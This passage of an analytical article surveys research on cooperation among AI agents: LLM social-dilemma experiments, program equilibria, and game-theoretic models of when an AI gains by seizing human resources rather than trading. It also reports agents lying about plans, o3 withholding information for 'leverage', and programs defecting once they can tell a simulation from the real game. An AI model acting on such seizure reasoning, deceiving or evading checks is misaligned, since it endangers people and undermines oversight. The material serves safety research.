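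Both studies measure how well a model writes aggressive strategies on request, not how aggressive it is. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, so they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91% as much as the cooperative ones, up from 61%, and aggression won 23% of simulations from an equal start, up from 2%. Better models may therefore make aggression more successful. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues, who developed the method, found worse outcomes with newer models in populations of hundreds.

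### Cooperating whatever the stakes

A group of models that all cooperate may be following a habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game first used to study climate agreements. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends with fewer than 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability $p$.

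An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone contributes that share, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability $1-p$, an average of 36 when $p$ is 0.1 and 4 when $p$ is 0.9. So the group does best to contribute nothing if $p$ is below 1/2 and to meet the target exactly if $p$ is above 1/2. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk.

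Huynh and colleagues had six copies of each model play together. The table shows how much the average player contributed. In the last three columns, the prompt used more neutral wording and said that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
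| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Under the original prompt, four of the five models paid even when there was no risk, which helped nobody. Neutral wording alone did not change this much, but stating the goal did. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. People respond more to the risk. In the original experiment, human groups met the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

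The models may have understood the game. When asked separately which plan would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly gave the right answer and changed it as the risk changed, yet they kept contributing the same amount. Strong risk aversion might explain contributing 20 even at 10% risk, but it can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

Habits that work among copies of one model can fail when different models play together. Six copies of Gemini always met the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B met it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, and the Gemini copies contributed exactly their own share, which left no margin to cover the shortfall.

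Huynh and colleagues then simulated selection among the models. In a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least in a group earns more than the others. Small populations favour extortioners for the same reason. At 90% risk, groups produced by this selection met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 with random groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

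### Sharing a fishery

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, in which models share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the fishery, where five agents running the same model privately decide how much to catch. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units of fish, whatever remains after each catch doubles, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units. The game lasts at most 12 rounds.

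If each agent takes 10, the remaining 50 units grow back to 100, and the fishery lasts. If one agent takes 20 once, the next round starts with 80. Unless the others notice and take less, the stock then falls to 60, then 20, and then runs out, even if that agent goes back to taking 10.

Few models sustained the shared resource in the original GovSim study. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences rather than to selfishness, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models survived longer. GovSim let agents negotiate after each catch, and in some tests it gave them a hint about what would happen if everyone took as much as they planned to. A model that does well with negotiation and hints may not do well without them.

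Agents in GovSim can harm each other only by overfishing. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which agents can also build weapons and seize each other's industry. Agents that could see their neighbours' holdings attacked more often, but more of the shared environment survived, so a change that improves conservation can also increase conflict. Some agents lied about their plans even when the prompt hadn't said they could.

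### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

In tests described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, early language models cooperated at least as often as typical people. Two 2025 papers, one by Li and Shirado and the other by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reported that models trained to reason step by step gave less and free-rode more.

Tewolde and colleagues found a less clear difference between models that reasoned first and those that didn't. In their unaided games, newer models defected either way, and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with or without reasoning. They suggest this may be because developers now train all models partly on text written by reasoning models, though they didn't test that explanation.

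Reasoning may make models follow incentives more closely, including incentives to cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, with models that don't reason first. The reasoning models responded more strongly to the partner's strategy. In a "harmony game", where cooperating is always the better choice, only the reasoning models cooperated every time. Following incentives more closely would also explain why more capable models do better in GovSim, where an agent loses its future catch if the lake's fish stock collapses.

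*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models on tasks where an agent loses nothing by helping another. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often withheld information anyway, and it mentioned "leverage" and its "bargaining position" in its private notes. It may have been using a strategy suited to negotiation, where withholding information could make sense. GPT-4.1-mini also did badly, but through incompetence.

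### Why the results conflict

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nearly always defected in CoopEval's unaided games, cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's test. The two tests differ in at least two ways. In CoopEval, models were told to maximise their own points in a single round, while Affonso gave them the rules and history of a ten-round game and asked for a choice.

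Models also differ in how they treat a known last round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as expected of a player that cooperates only to avoid retaliation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may have come to treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may not reason backwards from the end.

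A model's cooperation rate also depends on its partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected, so with different partners its average could have been almost anywhere between those two figures. Affonso paired the nine largest models only with fixed programs such as tit for tat, while the smaller models also played each other. This difference may partly explain why the large Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time and the small ones about 40%.

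These cooperation rates show no consistent rise or fall across model generations. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

The word "cooperate" can mean different things. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time by the paper's measure, but contributed only 10 of their 20 tokens on average. The paper's Qwen agents contributed nothing, although another Qwen model contributed almost its full share in the climate game.

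### Incentives, training and instructions

CoopEval provides the best evidence that incentives matter. The models had the same goal throughout, and their payoffs rose from 7% to 80% of the maximum when they could sign contracts. Their explanations usually referred to maximising their own payoff, though these explanations may not reflect what determined their choices.

In the same study, Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation produced slightly more cooperation when they made another round less likely. Incentives can't explain this, because players then had less to lose from a bad record. Similarly, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the small models it tested cooperated somewhat less when they kept the same opponent, whereas people cooperated more.

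*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined how training affects cooperation in seven families of small open models. It compared three versions of each: one trained only to predict text, one also trained on example answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. When they could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point for the first version, 8 for the second and 11 for the third.

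The later versions also cooperated less overall. In a game where each player could pay to help two others, the text-only versions helped about 54% of the time when the benefit was highest, and the later versions helped 16% and 12% of the time. The text-only versions helped about as often when the benefit was less than half as large. Their choices were close to random, so the comparison doesn't show that later training removed a tendency to help. In the public goods game, the later versions responded more to a fall in the return on contributions.

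Instructions can override much of this behaviour. In the climate game, stating the goal nearly eliminated pointless contributions by Claude and Gemini. An agent whose owner tells it to maximise profit may therefore behave very differently than a test with a neutral prompt would predict.

Most of these tests used small models or models from 2025 and early 2026. The newest models in the climate game were GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Chassang's beer farms used gpt-6-luna. No published test of this kind appears to cover Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 or the larger GPT-6 models. Cooperation has varied so much between versions from the same company that results for older models are a poor guide to how the untested ones will behave.

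## Which conditions artificial agents meet

Most results on cooperation and hierarchy come from models of animals, people or very simple programs. Each result applies to AI agents only if they meet its conditions. The table compares AI agents with people on seven of these conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI agents compare with people |
|---|---|---|
| **Future dealings** | Retaliation needs a next round | Better if the software runs indefinitely, worse if its owner soon replaces it |
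| **Lasting identity** | A bad record must follow whoever earned it | Worse, because copies and new accounts take little effort |
| **Exposure to punishment** | The penalty must hurt whoever decides | Worse, unless it reaches the owner |
| **Comparable power** | The victim must be able to hit back | Less reliable, because copying and upgrades can change an agent's power quickly |
| **Observable conduct** | Others must see who defected | Better for code and logs, worse for the aims of a large neural network |
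| **Costly exit** | A defector must lose something by leaving | Worse if the agent can move to other computers, better if its owner controls where it runs |
| **Payoffs that track resources** | Scarcity and selection act through payoffs | Less reliable, because training can produce goals that have little to do with resources |

Copying makes agents harder to identify and punish. Suppose agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. Agents cooperate with anyone who isn't on a public list of defectors. An agent that defects every round and returns under a new name each time gets 3 per round, minus the cost of the name. If a name costs less than 1, the agent does better than the 2 per round it would get by cooperating. People can also return under new names online, but a program can open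 accounts much faster. Requiring a deposit of more than 1, which defectors lose, would remove the incentive to defect.

Suppose a theft brings in 5 and the victim's only remedy is to have the thief deleted. An agent that expects to earn 10 over the rest of its working life, and cares only about those earnings, won't steal. But if the agent works for a lineage that can replace it for 1, the lineage gains 4 from the theft. A fine of more than 5 would deter both, as long as the lineage has assets that a court can seize.

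Easy exit helps defectors escape, but in the models of leadership it also stopped leaders from taking too much.

### Programs that read each other

Programs can sometimes read each other's code instead of having to guess intentions, as people do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. In a "program equilibrium", neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

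Cooperation can then be an equilibrium even if the players meet only once, without reputations or the threat of later retaliation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces a defector, and so gets at most 1.

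CliqueBot is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, can make such a program defect against an otherwise identical copy. Programs written separately by two teams would almost never match.

More robust programs respond to what the other program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic for this. A "FairBot" searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but a result called Löb's theorem prevents this. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "a proof of $S$ would make $S$ true", then it can prove $S$. Let $S$ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

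1. If there were a proof of $S$, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so $S$ would be true.
2. The first step follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove $S$. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

A FairBot facing a program that always defects finds no proof that the program will cooperate, so it defects too. The 2016 paper extends Löb's theorem to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

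A program can also run the other program to see what it does. To avoid an endless loop, "$\epsilon$GroundedFairBot" cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. If the other program cooperates with probability $q$, its owner averages

$$1 + 2\,[\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)q] - q \;=\; 1 + 2\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,q.$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.05, this is 1.1 for a program that always defects and 2 for one that always cooperates. The calculation assumes that the other program can't tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would do best to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

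Simulation becomes harder with more players. In a three-player game, each program has two others to simulate, so when $\epsilon$ is 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. The programs can avoid this by sharing random numbers so that every branch stops at the same depth, but the number of simulations still doubles at each level.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers how programs of different kinds can cooperate. Suppose a FairBot meets a program that simulates it. The simulator is certain to cooperate if the FairBot does, so the FairBot can prove, by the same argument from Löb's theorem, that the simulator will cooperate.

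These results support only the weak claim. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium in which players choose their moves without randomizing remains an equilibrium when they submit programs instead, because each player can submit a program that always makes the same move. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium.

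They also apply more easily to short programs than to large AI systems. Nobody can yet predict what a language model will do by reading the billions of numbers inside it. But a model can write a short program to play for it, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in games where they do this. Someone still has to guarantee that the program shown to the other players is the one that will run.

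Reading each other's code could also help agents cooperate in ways that harm others. Pricing programs took a long time to learn to collude, but programs that read each other's code could keep prices high from the first day.

### When copies face a dilemma

Suppose two copies of an AI agent both want to maximise their combined earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each copy therefore does best to cooperate whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. *AI rights for human safety* likewise suggests treating millions of copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate.

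But copies can have different goals even if their code and instructions are the same. Suppose two rival shops use the same model, and each tells it to maximise "this shop's profit". The phrase refers to a different shop for each copy, so each gains 1 by defecting and they face the dilemma again. In Vallier's terms, the two copies belong to different lineages.

Some philosophers argue that exact copies should cooperate anyway. If two copies receive the same information and reason in the same way, they will make the same choice, so they will get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. Others reply that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting yields 1 more whatever the other copy does. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a long-running dispute in decision theory.

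The argument for cooperating weakens as the copies diverge. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability $s$. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects $2s$ from cooperating and $3-2s$ from defecting, so it cooperates only if $s$ is above 3/4. For two copies that have talked with different customers, $s$ may be lower than that.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explores a way for similar agents to cooperate that doesn't depend on settling the dispute. Suppose both agents see a test of how similar they are, and cooperate only if they pass it. An agent that switches to defecting becomes less similar, and the test detects this with probability $d$. The defector then averages $3-2d$. If the test also fails a share $a$ of pairs who would both have cooperated, those pairs average $2-a$. Cooperating is better if

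$$d > \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

With a false alarm rate of 10%, the test needs to detect only 55% of defectors. People have no comparable test of how similarly they make decisions.

### When taking beats trading

The threat of retaliation fails if an agent can remove everyone who might retaliate. Suppose an AI agent earns 10 per period by trading with people. It could instead try to seize what they own. With probability $p$ it succeeds and gets 30 per period forever, and otherwise it gets nothing. If it weights each period by $\delta$ relative to the one before, the two options are worth

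$$\text{trade: } \frac{10}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{seizure: } \frac{30p}{1-\delta}.$$

Trading is at least as good as the alternative only if $p$ is at most 1/3. Patience does not change this threshold, because it increases the value of both options in the same proportion. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting brings a short-term gain and a long-term loss, so patience favours cooperation.

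If fighting also has a one-off cost, patience can favour seizure. The table uses a cost of 40.

| $\delta$ | Value of trading | Value of seizing if $p = 0.5$ | Seizing pays if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 50 | 35 | 0.60 |
| **0.9** | 100 | 110 | 0.47 |
| **0.95** | 200 | 260 | 0.40 |

A patient agent is less deterred by the losses because it expects to enjoy the gains for longer. If $p$ is below 1/3, however, seizing is not worthwhile at any level of patience.

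Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a similar effect in a model of conflict over time. The two sides wasted more when they valued the future more, had larger initial resources, could expect faster growth or had more effective means of fighting. Advanced AI might bring both fast growth and effective weapons.

Peace is also less attractive if both sides have to stay armed. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) examine cases where rivals can't make lasting agreements about weapons and the winner of a fight is stronger afterwards. If the agent in the example must spend 4 of its 10 on defence in every period of peace but none after winning, the threshold for $p$ falls from 1/3 to 1/5, even before adding a one-off cost.

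McBride and Skaperdas had people choose between settling for a certain payoff and entering a risky conflict. Participants chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. The researchers note that peaceful equilibria based on threats may exist alongside conflict in some settings.

Hirshleifer's condition for a stable balance of power also matters for artificial agents. If a small lead in strength is enough to win a contest, one side could use a single upgrade or a large batch of copies to push $p$ past the threshold before the other side can respond.

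### Which goals make trade attractive

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) conclude in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that a wider range of agents also trade only as long as trading brings them more than taking. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent seeks the outcome it values most across all of them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but can take resources there with a plan that yields at least as many resources as it uses. If those resources allow a better outcome elsewhere than it could achieve without them, every optimal plan takes something from that region.

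In their simplest example, each region is a row of bits. Destroying a bit yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose people live in a region of ten ones, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in another region of twelve zeros. If it leaves the people alone, it can destroy six of its own zeros to change the other six. If it destroys the people's ten bits, it needs to destroy only one of its own zeros and can change the other eleven.

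Caring slightly about people doesn't stop the agent from destroying the ones in their region. If it values each of those ten ones a tenth as much as a one in its own region, it loses 1 by destroying them all and gains 5.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two earlier arguments. J. Storrs Hall argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to gain from trade, and Mark Waser argued that cooperation is useful for almost any goal. In the model, both arguments hold as long as trade is the easiest way to get resources, which is less likely once an AI is much stronger than everyone else combined.

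The result depends heavily on how easy it is to take resources. Bits can't resist being taken, but robbing people who resist might use more resources than it gains. The model also has only one decision-maker, which treats other agents as part of its environment and always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can't show when a system with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

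In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but doubts that this predicts much about what an agent will do, because the agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove that AI agents will seek power, including this one.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such systems are less likely to succeed and have less reason to try. Whether they try depends on how much they value cooperation compared with both victory and defeat. People can therefore reduce the risk by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly committing to reward cooperation.

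Suppose the agent in the trading example has no use for more than 12 per period. Seizing everything is then worth 12 instead of 30, so trading is better unless $p$ is above 10/12, or 83%. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon on joint work with Shulman, gives a more extreme case. An AI that wants only a limited number of copies of some genome may prefer a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10% chance of all of it.

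Salamon also points out that people may break their promises. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that people will let it keep trading, trade is worth 6 on average, and the threshold falls from 83% to 50%. Small promises that people can keep quickly are easier to believe. The approach also assumes that developers can give an AI a limited goal.

Salamon also suggests making an AI so impatient that it never plans an escape. This fits the example with a cost of fighting, in which only patient agents attack at moderate values of $p$. But an impatient agent is harder to deter with later punishment, and Salamon warns that it might tamper with the clock it uses to measure time.

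### Cooperation that leaves people out

AI agents might cooperate well with each other and still treat people badly. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, and that the same could hold for AI systems that disregard people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, even without bad intentions. An AI that helps developers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, even if the developers asked it to.

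Several of the mechanisms that sustain cooperation could work between AI agents but not between AI agents and people. Suppose an AI agent gives up 1 unit of payoff each round to help a partner. If another AI gives it 3 in return, repeated cooperation is an equilibrium when $\delta$ is above 1/3. If a person can give it only 1.2 in return, $\delta$ has to be above 0.83, and if the person can give less than 1, cooperation is not an equilibrium however patient the agent is. People also can't show an AI their source code, so CliqueBot would defect against every human.

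However, selection doesn't have to favour selfish AI, because developers and customers can choose to copy the systems that serve them best. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to limit that choice. His argument that selection favours selfish AI is strongest where a system's owner profits while others bear the harm, since a customer who is harmed can stop using the system.

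### Legal rights as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI rights for human safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose making trade with humans worth more to AIs than conflict. In their model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither side attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Threatening AIs with legal penalties wouldn't change this, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to lose. A treaty not to attack wouldn't work either, since no court would be left to punish a successful attacker. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for designing a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Contracts also produced the most cooperation in CoopEval, though the experiment guaranteed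 that every player honoured them.

Each trade in the model gives both sides 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. This total gives later trades the same weight as earlier ones. If each trade is instead worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, even an endless series is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Traders who deal every day can meet this condition if they discount the future by less than about 20% a year, but traders who deal once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06%. Discounting can therefore make an attack worth more than any number of trades, whereas Salib and Goldstein suggest that it would generally just increase the number of trades needed.

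The model also treats the 5,000 as a one-off gain. If the winner could use the seized resources to earn income forever, patience would raise the value of attacking too, as in the trade-or-seizure example. The outcome would then depend on whether people can offer an AI more through trade than it could expect to get by taking what they have.

Salib and Goldstein think people may be able to keep trading with AIs, even if AIs become better at every task. If maintaining its own servers would take computing time worth 100 to an AI, and a person would do the job for 40, the AI gains 60 by hiring the person. But this works only if supporting people doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of advanced computer chips has reason to trade, because people don't need those chips to live, but an AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive.

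Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases, neither side could copy itself or quickly become far more capable than the other.

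Mutual attack is an equilibrium even if trade is worth more than attacking, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If long-term trade is worth 6,000, each side prefers to trade only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is below one half. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights while they are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate.

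Rights could also help AIs build up the power to attack later. Suppose the agent in the trade-or-seizure example starts with a 20% chance of winning and uses its earnings to raise that to 50%. If fighting causes no losses, it trades at first and then attacks. People who foresee this may attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AIs rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. They also want AIs to be required to report to regulators, and people to invest in defences that keep an attacker's losses high.
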